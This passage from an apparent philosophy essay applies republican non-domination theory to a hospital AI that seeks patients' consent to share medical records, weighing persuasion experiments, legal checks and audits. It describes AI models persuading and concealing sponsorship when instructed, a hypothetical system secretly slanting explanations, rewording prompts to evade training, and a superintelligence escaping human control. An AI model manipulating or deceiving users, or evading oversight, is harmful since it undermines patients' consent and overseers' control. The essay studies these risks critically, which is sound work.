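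Their own worry about automation is that people can't sensibly resent a machine. A patient who learns that a nurse misled her can reproach the nurse, who is likely to feel it. If the system misled her, she can reproach the managers, but they may say, sometimes truthfully, that they couldn't have foreseen what it would write. Automation can therefore leave her dependent on fewer people while making those people harder to hold to account.

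### Whose power it is

A shopping experiment gives some idea of how much depends on the instructions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a title from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page and others chatted with one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of those answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

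| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

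The five models didn't differ significantly within any of these conditions. Changing the instructions moved the same models from 26.8% to 61.2%, so the power over the readers lay mainly with whoever wrote the instructions. Not all of this persuasion was interference in Pettit's sense, since a model may honestly praise a good book. Hiding the sponsorship comes closer to interference, because many readers would care whether somebody had paid for the recommendation.

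By the conditions for holding a power, the hospital is the clearest dominating party. It can rewrite the prompt today without anyone else's agreement, and staff who have seen trial results know what effect to expect. The developer's power is broader and less direct. Besides eight prompting strategies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three forms of additional training designed to make models as persuasive as possible, so a developer can make its model more persuasive in every hospital that uses it. Whether the developer dominates this patient depends on whether it could get its way without the hospital. It probably could if it can update the model remotely and nobody at the hospital tests the updates.

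The hospital and the developer may also hold the power jointly. Suppose the model won't lie to patients unless the developer lifts a restriction, and the developer lifts it for any customer who asks. Lovett and Pettit would call the two a capable team, because each can count on the other and the contract gives them a plan. But if the hospital would have to persuade an unwilling developer, the developer's refusal is a check on the hospital, though the patient has no say in it.

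In one situation, only the system could dominate the patient. The hospital tells it to explain accurately and the developer intends the same, but its training happened to reward agreement, so it has learned to slant its explanations when a patient hesitates, and neither organisation knows. If the system is aware of this power in the functional sense above and can use it more or less at will, it dominates her. If not, nobody does, and a misleading explanation is more like a misprint in a leaflet, though she still has grounds for complaint. Once the staff discover the problem and leave the system running, they hold the power themselves.

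### Advertisements and feeds

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies republican theory to everyday software and treats algorithms, their developers and company executives as holders of dominating power. Many of its cases concern power that somebody used. In a 2014 experiment, researchers made some people's Facebook feeds more positive or more negative, and the emotions in those people's own posts shifted the same way. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, and the company had to decide whether to allow it. OpenAI cut off a man's access to ChatGPT after he used it to build a chatbot candidate for mayor.

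Other cases rest on unused power. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could promote or bury content to the detriment of Americans, who couldn't hold it to account. Hamilton's smallest example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who uses a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, so Hamilton thinks a theory of non-interference wouldn't count his loss. But Carter's version of that theory would count it, because the man can't both shop in his usual way and keep his secret. The advertising system also differs from a master who holds back, because it would routinely show the advertisements, and the man is avoiding something he expects to happen.

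Hamilton claims that social media algorithms compromise freedom "whether or not these algorithms actually radicalize users". If that means only that a company can dominate people without using its power over them, it is ordinary republican doctrine. But the company must have that power. Hamilton cites research that dispels some of the fears about extremist recommendations. If years of such recommendations had changed few minds, that would be weak evidence that companies can't change minds this way, since they were trying to keep people watching, not to convert them. Keeping a post out of everyone's feed removes an option, so we don't need such evidence to show that a company has power when it can hide content. To show that it has the power to change what people think, we need to know what happens when somebody tries.

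Users can leave companies like Google, but Hamilton argues that this would mean giving up most of the internet, often including tools they need for work, and that those who leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users help elect. The patient could more easily end a conversation with the hospital, if she knew she had a reason to.

### What the experiments on persuasion found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI model or a human without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group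 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each figure is the AI's lead in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
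| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. For a republican, this last finding is the most worrying in the paper. Much of the AI's power to steer people may come from informing them, which isn't interference, but people who can't tell true claims from false ones have little protection if whoever runs the system switches to false ones.

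In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections a year away but less so about consent, because the hospital needs the patient's agreement for only one afternoon, and the researchers may have her records by the time she reconsiders.

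Signing something is closer to the patient's choice than rating an opinion is, and a separate study measured signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

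In both projects the participants were paid volunteers, and they had little to lose from the acts. People deciding about their medical records may be more careful, or less careful if they trust the hospital.

### From an average to one patient

The models in these experiments were told to persuade, so the experiments measure how likely an attempt is to succeed. That likelihood is what concerns Lovett and Pettit, but the experiments measure it only for groups.

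The averages in the book experiment give only a range for how many readers the chat won over. With the search page, 22.4 readers in 100 chose a sponsored book, and with the persuasive chat 61.2 did. If the chat put nobody off a sponsored book, it won over the difference, 38.8 readers. If it put off all 22.4 who would have chosen one anyway, it won over 61.2. So it won over between half and about four-fifths of the 77.6 readers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. But those readers had no objection to sponsored books. They were undecided among many titles, so they were more like a patient who has never thought about her records than one who means to refuse.

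Figures for people who began on the other side are more relevant. Of those who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The 48% overstates what the AI's arguments achieved, because some people change their answer after any conversation and someone mildly opposed needs little persuasion to switch. The effect on signing petitions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The average of 19.7 points therefore mostly describes sympathisers whom the conversation moved to act, and it would also overstate the system's power over a patient who was against sharing.

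So an average can overstate the power over reluctant patients as well as understate it. Testing the same patient repeatedly wouldn't settle how much power the hospital has over her, since the first conversation would change how she heard the second. The hospital can know that it has a fair chance of overcoming a typical refusal. That is enough for some degree of domination on Pettit's view, if the hospital's means include lying, but it doesn't justify saying flatly that the hospital could have turned this patient's no into a yes.

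### The friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow asks what would follow if success were almost certain and extended to every choice. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we are lucky. Much writing on superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than people at almost everything, asks how to make it care about human welfare. Sparrow thinks we would be enslaved even if it did.

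1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests as they see them.
2. A benevolent holder of such a power still has it.
3. The power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing its holder.
4. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to check it.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
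6. Freedom matters so much that we have strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

The first two premises are standard republican theory. The third deals with an AI that consults us before acting. Sparrow says power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that a ruler must listen to the people and lose the power to act if they remain unconvinced. An AI that listened out of kindness would meet only the first requirement. Sparrow takes the fourth premise from writers on superintelligence such as Nick Bostrom, without claiming to know whether such a machine is likely. If people could always switch the machine off, the argument would fail at this premise. The sixth premise is a judgement about value, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become pets.

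Sparrow's disagreement with Sparks and Jayaram is smaller than it looks, because they recommend software on the grounds that it has no will for people to depend on, while Sparrow fears a machine that has a will. The fourth premise also distinguishes Sparrow's machine from the hospital's system, which its managers can unplug.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, which Luck expects many people, including some unbelievers, to find hard to accept. Luck doesn't deny that God or a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but thinks it is a mistake to want as much freedom as possible. Luck imagines a corrupted humanity that sets out to destroy every rival civilisation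 in the galaxy. If its AI can't act against human interests, the plan goes ahead, but if the AI steps in, the future is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons, and compares such domination to the power that parents have over children.

A republican can prefer the second future without giving up much, because in the first, humanity destroys or dominates everyone else, and anyone who cares about all beings' freedom has a republican reason to want that stopped. The example shows that domination can be worth accepting. It doesn't show how anyone could know that a machine would interfere only for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would. God is good by definition in Luck's argument, but people would have to find out whether the machine was good without, according to Sparrow,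 having the means to control it. Luck's argument doesn't support the hospital's case, because a patient who keeps her records private isn't planning an atrocity.

### Training a system not to manipulate

Developers can train a model to avoid manipulation, and that seems different from hoping that a master stays kind. Sparrow similarly argues that we would still be at the mercy of a machine that simply never wanted to harm us. We would be free only if its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. Luck answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents.

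Whether training is more like a phobia or mere self-restraint depends on what it would take to undo it, and the answer varies with whose power we are considering.

| Whose power | What would undo the training | What the training amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The system's | New training, which it can't normally give itself | A missing option, if the training holds under any instructions |
| The hospital's | A different model, or a prompt that gets round the training | An obstacle, as high as the cost of getting past it |
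| The developer's | A decision to train the model again | Self-restraint |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet. A model can still manipulate patients if it refuses when the prompt uses the word "manipulate" but complies when the prompt reads "offer warm encouragement". All five of Salvi and colleagues' models promoted the sponsored books when prompted to, and concealed the promotion on request, so their training had left that option open to any shop. The same models might still refuse to lie about medical records.

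Good behaviour alone can't show which rows apply. If a system has gone through 3,000 conversations without manipulating anyone, a statistician can be 95% confident that it manipulates in fewer than about one in a thousand conversations of that kind. This is evidence about how often it manipulates under its present instructions. To learn whether it can manipulate, a tester has to instruct it to, reword the instruction when it refuses, and keep trying. An auditor can do this with a copy of the software, but a slave whose master has left him alone for thirty years has no copy of the master to provoke. The doubt about settled character is therefore easier to reduce for an AI system than in the case republicans usually discuss.

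Even if the training succeeded completely, it would protect the patient only from the system and, as long as switching models was difficult, from the hospital. The training depends on the developer's will, and the patient has no more control over the developer than the slave has over his master. If the developer can replace the model overnight, the option of lying to her may return the next day.

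## Institutional checks on a power to steer consent

A developer who trains a model not to manipulate patients can also retrain it. The patient would be safer with a check that still held if the developer or the hospital changed its mind. Since the system can steer any answer she gives it, that check has to operate outside the conversation.

Institutions can check a power by taking it away, discouraging its use, giving the person under it a say over it, or making it easy for her to leave. Lawyers developed versions of all four long before anyone asked what software might do to a patient. Some apply as soon as somebody holds a power. Others apply only after somebody has abused it, so they don't protect the willing patient, whom nobody steered.

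| What the check does | A legal example | What brings it into play |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away the power, or what its holder could gain by it | The ban on trustees dealing with a trust for their own benefit | Holding the power |
| Makes the power costly to use | Courts undoing a gift that someone got by undue influence | Using it |
| Gives the person a say over it | An appeal to a mental health tribunal | Usually, using it |
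| Lets the person leave | Divorce, or withdrawing consent to the use of one's data | Her own decision |

### Influence in the English courts

English courts will set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by undue influence over another. The leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals. All eight arose from loans for which a wife had put up her share of the family home to support her husband or a business he ran.

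Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, distinguished having influence from abusing it. In some relationships, including that of doctor and patient, courts presume that one side has influence over the other, and the doctor can't escape the presumption by showing that this patient never trusted him. But a court will infer that he abused his influence only if the transaction also calls for an explanation, as a gift of most of the patient's property would. Lord Nicholls thought it absurd to suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent, or every patient's agreement to pay a reasonable fee.

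This is a workable answer to the worry that influence is too common to complain about. The court accepts that the doctor has influence over the patient who pays his fee, but has no reason to think he misused it. It investigates "how the intention was produced", an old phrase that Lord Nicholls repeats. An accurate explanation produced the patient's intention to share her records, so a court would have nothing to set aside. English judges treat influence as evidence of possible abuse, not as a wrong in itself.

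The rule for banks comes closer to what a republican wants. A bank seldom knows what a husband has told his wife about a loan, so the House of Lords required banks to take the same steps whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The bank must write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor. It must send the solicitor the facts about her husband's finances and wait for written confirmation that the solicitor has explained the risks. The solicitor should see her face to face, without her husband, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. These steps are meant to make any misuse of the husband's influence less likely to succeed, without anyone investigating whether it has occurred.

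The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) made it clearer when a bank must act. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had borrowed £384,000 together, and the bank understood that £39,500 of it would pay off his car loan and credit card. The lower courts looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as ordinary joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held that the bank must take the protective steps if more than a trivial part of a loan pays one borrower's debts, because the risk varies from couple to couple and is not for the lender to judge. A woman in her position therefore gets the same protection whether or not her partner is bullying her.

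The protection works better against deception than against undue influence. Lord Bingham thought the steps should virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but would only reduce the risk that he had overborne her. Lord Nicholls likewise accepted that a person may understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone's undue influence. An adviser for the patient would probably catch a lie about who reads her records, but would find it harder to undo her lifelong habit of agreeing with hospitals.

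### Trustees and divided loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who holds a power for another person's benefit, such as a trustee or a company director. Under two strict rules, fiduciaries may not act where their own interests conflict with their duty, unless they have authority to, and they must hand over any unauthorised profit. A trustee who sells himself a family's house without authority breaks the first rule, even if the price is fair and the family loses nothing.

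Criddle (2017), in *Liberty in Loyalty*, argues that the duty of loyalty serves mainly to prevent domination, by ensuring that the power people entrust to a fiduciary doesn't leave them subject to his will. Lawyers usually explain the duty as a precaution against cheating. On Criddle's account, the family has a complaint against the honest trustee because he put himself in a position to sell their house on whatever terms suited him. Criddle uses the theory to argue against recent US efforts to relax both rules.

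The strictness of the rules doesn't by itself favour Criddle's explanation. If honest and dishonest sales look alike from outside, a lawmaker who cares only about preventing cheating also has reason to ban both. The republican account explains what is wrong with the honest sale, while the precautionary account treats it as a harmless act caught by the ban. In *The Non-Domination Principle in Fiduciary Law*, Boni-Saenz (2017) welcomes Criddle's theory as a robust alternative to classical liberal ones, and expects that liberals might defend their own theory, rethink fiduciary law altogether, or deny that a theory's fit with existing law matters much.

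Courts rarely overturn a fiduciary's decision unless there was an unauthorised conflict of interest or some other flagrant abuse, as Criddle notes in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2017). Critics find this leniency embarrassing in a body of law with such stern language about loyalty, but Criddle thinks republican theory makes sense of it. A republican might argue that a judge who could remake any decision he disliked would himself hold a wide power over a trust's beneficiaries. But the beneficiaries still depend on the trustee's judgement in every matter where he has nothing to gain, and a trustee who overrides their wishes for their own good looks rather like a kindly master.

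The same principle applies to a hospital asking for records, whether or not the law regards it as a fiduciary when it does so. If the hospital earns £50 for each record it passes on, it has a financial interest in the answer, so it shouldn't control the question, even if it would have worded it fairly.

### Two European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more directly to power that somebody merely holds. Under GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, an organisation should not rely on consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between it and the person whose data it wants, particularly if it is a public authority. Nobody has to show that the organisation took advantage of the imbalance. Consent is also presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate. For example, a hospital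 should not treat a single yes as consent to both a cancer study and an insurer's pricing model. Recitals explain a regulation and aren't binding on their own, but they guide how courts and regulators read the binding articles.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) also cover the use of power. Any inappropriate pressure or influence that prevents a person from exercising her free will makes her consent invalid.

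The rule on imbalance need not conflict with the view that a person can validly consent to someone who has an unused power over her. Lawmakers can refuse to let organisations rely on a class of consents without claiming that everyone who gave one was unwilling. Similarly, a judge may not hear her own brother's case, even if she would have decided it fairly.

The rule can also leave the patient with less say than before. Consent is only one of the legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data, and a public hospital might rely on another, such as carrying out a task in the public interest. Subject to safeguards, it might then share her records for research without her consent. The hospital would have no reason to steer her, because it would not need her to agree, but she would still be subject to its power over her records.

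Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024, has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A lie that got a reluctant patient's records might meet these conditions, depending on how sharing the records would affect her, but the willing patient's case meets none of them.

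A company can break the ban by selling such a system as well as by running one, so the ban can apply before the system is used. But a general model that explains things accurately until someone tells it to lie probably isn't such a system when it is sold. A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list tiredness.

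### Redesigning the request

To ask for records without keeping an uncontrolled power over the answer, the hospital could start by having a separate body, with no income from the records, write the request. The system would show that text to every patient and could not add to it. This removes the power to lie or slant the wording, as long as the hospital can't override the text. The body would also need to fix the time of day and the number of times the system may ask. Otherwise the hospital could put a fair question to a patient when she was tired, or repeat it every week until she agreed.

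An independent adviser could then answer questions that the fixed text doesn't. The English rules for solicitors translate quite well to this role. The adviser should talk to the patient without the system present, and should refuse to confirm the consent if the hospital withholds information, such as who is paying for the study. He should tell her what he thinks but not decide for her, because independent advice doesn't mean independent approval, as an earlier judge quoted by Lord Nicholls put it. He should also explain that his confirmation would protect the hospital, just as a solicitor's confirmation protects the bank by making it harder for the wife to claim later that nobody told her the risks.

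The House of Lords decided that a wife's solicitor may also act for her husband, partly because a separate one would add significantly to the bill. If a twenty-minute advice call costs £30, advising 10,000 patients would cost the hospital £300,000. The hospital might prefer to pay only for patients who seem unsure, but its own system would then decide who seemed unsure. A safer rule, like the one for banks, would give every patient advice whenever the hospital stands to gain and the request has nothing to do with the patient's own treatment.

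A delay helps against influence that works by catching her at a bad moment. Her consent might count only if she repeated it a week later to someone other than the system. In the experiments on political persuasion, most of the effect had faded after five to ten months, but this doesn't show that a week is long enough. A delay also does little against a lie, because she may still believe it a week later.

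The right to withdraw protects her for longer, if she can use it without going through the system. European law already lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. But withdrawing consent doesn't remove what researchers have already learned, so the hospital would do best to hold the records back until the waiting period ends. She may also want to leave the hospital. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* points out that a state can make patients less vulnerable to particular providers by widening the choice of services, without asking anything of the patients.

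Logs would let an auditor read what the system wrote. If it misled patients in one conversation in a hundred, an auditor who read 300 conversations at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If it misled one patient in ten thousand, perhaps because only a few records were valuable enough to justify it, the chance would be 3%. The auditor would also have to know the facts, since a conversation that never mentions the insurer behind the study looks like an honest one. Logs also record only what happened, so the willing patient's log would contain an accurate explanation and would not show that the system could have steered the patient's choice.

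Outside testing can reveal an unused power, because testers can order a copy of the system to win over people who play reluctant patients. Their findings hold only for the version they tested. In the e-book shopping experiment, changing the instructions was enough to more than double the share of readers who chose sponsored titles. So an approval should name the model, the hospital's instructions and the patient information the system can see, and nobody should be able to change any of these until the testers have checked the new version. This rule would prevent a developer from replacing the model overnight. Testing alone doesn't remove a power, so somebody has to be able to act on the results.

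A tribunal could check this power. Mental health tribunals already hear appeals from people whom doctors have detained. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* proposes that such bodies should review "the ability to interfere and not merely its exercise". The willing patient could then bring a case without claiming that anyone had misled her. The hospital would have to produce its instructions to the system, its contract with the developer and the test results. The tribunal would ask whether the system could mislead a patient who refused, who could make it do so, and what would stop them. It could order the hospital to adopt the fixed wording or stop asking. No English or European rule described here gives her anything quite like this.

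Designers can take account of domination before a tribunal has anything to review. Maas (2025), in the Delft doctoral thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age*, calls this "design for non-domination". Maas gives three reasons why the people who develop and deploy AI in fields such as healthcare dominate those it affects: they make the decisions, the technology's opacity makes it hard to hold them to account, and wider social structures strengthen them and make it harder for others to challenge them.

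The first reason needs qualifying. A developer who decides how a scanner sorts images affects patients, but on Pettit's definition he dominates them only if he could also interfere in their choices. Maas's argument is more persuasive about remedies. Making a system explain itself would not help the patient much, because knowing how it picked its words gives her no way to stop it. Inviting a few patients to voluntary meetings that the developer may ignore would not help much either. Maas wants participation to have "teeth" and suggests looking at other ways of owning AI. In the hospital, a patients' panel might be able to block an update to the system. Public ownership of the model would end the developer's power to change it at will, but it would give that power to whoever ran the public body, and they would need the same checks.

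### What a penalty can and can't do

Where nobody can remove a power, a penalty may still discourage its use. Suppose the hospital's system can lie to a patient who leans towards refusing. Let *v* be what her record is worth to the hospital, *s* the chance that the lie works, *d* the chance that somebody proves it, and *F* the fine. If the hospital cares only about money, it loses by lying when

*d* × *F* > *s* × *v*

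So the fine has to be larger than *s* × *v* / *d*. If the lie works half the time, the smallest fines that would deter the hospital are as follows.

| Chance that somebody proves the lie | Record worth £50 | Record worth £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £250 | £1 million |
| 1 in 100 | £2,500 | £10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £25,000 | £100 million |

Routine lying by software is easier to deter than the last row suggests. If the system tells 3,000 lies and each has a one in a thousand chance of being discovered, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be. A regulator who found one could then search the logs for the rest. The 3,000 lies would earn the hospital about £75,000, so a single £80,000 fine for all of them would make the practice unprofitable.

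Fines that regulators set with ordinary patients in mind would give the least protection to the patients a hospital has most to gain from steering. A drug company might pay £200,000 for the record of a patient with a very rare mutation. The hospital would need to lie to her only once, so there would be no pattern for anyone to find.

Making the hospital delete the record and repay the money would reduce the value of lying. English courts do something similar when they set a transaction aside. But by then the company may have learned what it wanted.

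Republicans can disagree about whether such deterrence controls the power. Pettit counts penalties among external checks, and a large fine that is likely to be imposed makes interfering dangerous. But he and Lovett ask for protection that lowers the chance that someone who wants to interfere will succeed. A fine imposed a year later leaves that chance at one half. It only makes the hospital less likely to try, just as kindness makes a master less likely to interfere.

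A fine still protects the patient better than the hospital's kindness does, because the hospital can't cancel it by changing its mind. It would restrain a greedy hospital as well as a decent one, but it might not restrain a director who was convinced that one more record would cure a disease and was willing to pay any fine to get it. The patient also has no control over a penalty that only a regulator can pursue, but she has some if she can bring the case herself or with others.

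Maas quotes Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the big technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table. A law against shooting people gives whoever picks up the gun a reason not to fire, but it is better to unload the gun where possible, as it often is with software.

### Nothing to contest

Pettit relies heavily on contestation, the ability of people under a power to challenge it before an impartial body that can change the outcome. He adds that the law can't protect people unless they are brave enough to assert their rights. But bravery doesn't help people who don't know they have been steered. A patient who believes a lie about the researchers has no reason to complain, and readers in the book experiment seldom knew which titles the system had pushed.

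Some people can see the power and still not challenge it. O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination*, examines this problem among people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities. To contest domination, people must be able to recognise it and willing to object to it, and years in an institution can wear away both the ability and the willingness. O'Shea quotes a report by the US National Council on Disability, which found that many people with psychiatric disabilities become resigned and stop protesting openly. Former patients describe coming to believe that their opinions counted for little.

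Many exercises of power are too small to take to court. O'Shea calls this "micro-domination" and gives the example of psychiatric wards, where staff decide when patients eat, when they telephone and whom they see. No tribunal would hear a case about one missed telephone call, but together these decisions may shape a patient's whole life. A hospital that steered a patient a little on every form she signed would be doing something similar. O'Shea recommends smaller forums within institutions, where patients could regularly challenge local rules. Pettit's list of legal protections includes class actions, in which consumers with small individual losses sue together.

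Someone else can also look for the problem on patients' behalf, even if no patient suspects anything. Suppose 85 of every 100 patients consent, 15 of them only because the system lied about who will see their records. A caller who works for neither the hospital nor the developer could pick 20 of the consenting patients at random, tell them who will really see their records, and ask them again. If everyone who had consented only because of the lie changed her answer, there would be a 98% chance of at least one reversal.

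Asking a patient to consent again doesn't reveal an unused power to steer her choice, because a willing patient would say yes again. Only testing, or an inspection of the system and its instructions, could show what she had been exposed to. The people who test systems should therefore have to publish what they find, so that she could contest the power without first having to discover it.

### Who checks the checkers

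Each of these measures gives somebody a new power. The body that words the request could slant it, and the adviser could frighten a patient out of a study she would have been glad to join. Having no financial stake doesn't make either of them neutral. A privacy campaigner who believed that nobody should share medical records might push patients to refuse as effectively as the hospital had pushed them to agree, and a patient who wanted to agree would be no freer.

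If every checker needed another body to watch it, the series of bodies would never end. Pettit instead proposes that authorities monitor one another. He thinks that bodies with a specific task, such as courts and statistics offices, should generally be appointed rather than elected, under rules that make them open and accountable. In the hospital's case, the testers could publish results that the tribunal relies on, the tribunal could hear complaints about the adviser, and the patients' panel could ask a court to review the tribunal. The patient would then not lose protection just because one person had a change of heart.

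This helps more if the checkers can fail separately. Suppose the adviser and the auditor each miss one lie in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one lie in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the hospital's summary of the study, whatever deceives one will deceive the other, and one lie in ten gets through. In *Etridge*, the wives' lawyers complained of a similar failure in independent legal advice. They called the system a "charade" in which solicitors gave perfunctory advice and everyone, including the banks, knew it. Lord Nicholls responded by specifying what a solicitor must explain, but he still allowed the bank to assume that the solicitor had done the job properly unless it had reason to know otherwise.

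A checker may also have the power to help but no duty to. O'Shea makes this point about mental health law, which often lets professionals decide whether to step in, so that people depend on their forbearance even though everything they do is legal. A tribunal that could choose which patients to hear would leave a patient depending on its interest in her case, so she needs a right to a hearing.

Pettit often prefers to move contested questions out of public debate and into committees, tribunals and professional bodies. O'Shea's deeper objection is that this takes over the agency of the people it is meant to protect, who get less practice in defending themselves and become less able to notice and resist the next abuse. O'Shea proposes that disabled people's own organisations hold real decision-making power, and that people with experience of mental disorder sit on tribunals beside the professionals.

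O'Shea's proposal seems right for decisions about how the system works, because those affect every patient and the patients have to settle them together. A panel that they elect and can remove would judge the wording better than a committee of experts alone. But other patients shouldn't decide what happens to one patient's records, so the proposal works best if the panel controls how patients are asked and each patient decides for herself.

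### Losing the power to explain

Switching the system off and handing out a leaflet is the surest way to stop it from steering anyone, but that would also stop it from explaining things to patients. The ability to change a patient's mind with a lie is closely linked to the ability to change it with a good explanation. Marilyn Friedman, quoted by O'Shea, makes the general point that anyone able to help a person up the stairs can also throw her down them. In the debating experiments, the limits on speed and length that removed the AI's advantage also led it to make far fewer checkable claims.

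Suppose 60 patients in 100 understand the leaflet and 90 understand the system's explanation, though the system misleads three of them. Someone who cared only about preventing domination might choose the leaflet, which would leave 30 more patients deciding about something they hadn't understood. O'Shea replies to Friedman that republicans needn't prevent domination regardless of what else is lost. Protection from arbitrary power can be one important good among several, and securing it can mean losing too much care. Pettit could reach a similar conclusion without appealing to a second good, since a patient who can't follow the leaflet is hardly able to make the choice, and on his account people must be able to make a choice before they can be free to make it.

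Fixed rules have a similar drawback. O'Shea warns that if carers may do only what a rule specifies, they can't use their judgement about the person in front of them. The separate body's text might not mention adoption, for example, but an adopted patient who doesn't know her family history may need to ask what her records could reveal about relatives she has never met. Sending every such question to an adviser would be slow, and some patients would give up.

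A hospital may be able to keep most of the explanation if it limits what the system knows and records instead of removing its power to persuade. The system could answer any question about the study, using facts checked by someone outside the hospital, but it would not see the patient's history or record her decision. She would give her decision to a person or on a separate form. The system would not be told whether she had refused, so the hospital couldn't use it to pursue her afterwards. It might still guess from her questions that she was reluctant, and it could still slant what it told everybody, but a tester posing as a patient would encounter the same slant. The system also couldn't tell the patient what the study meant for her own illness unless she chose to describe it.
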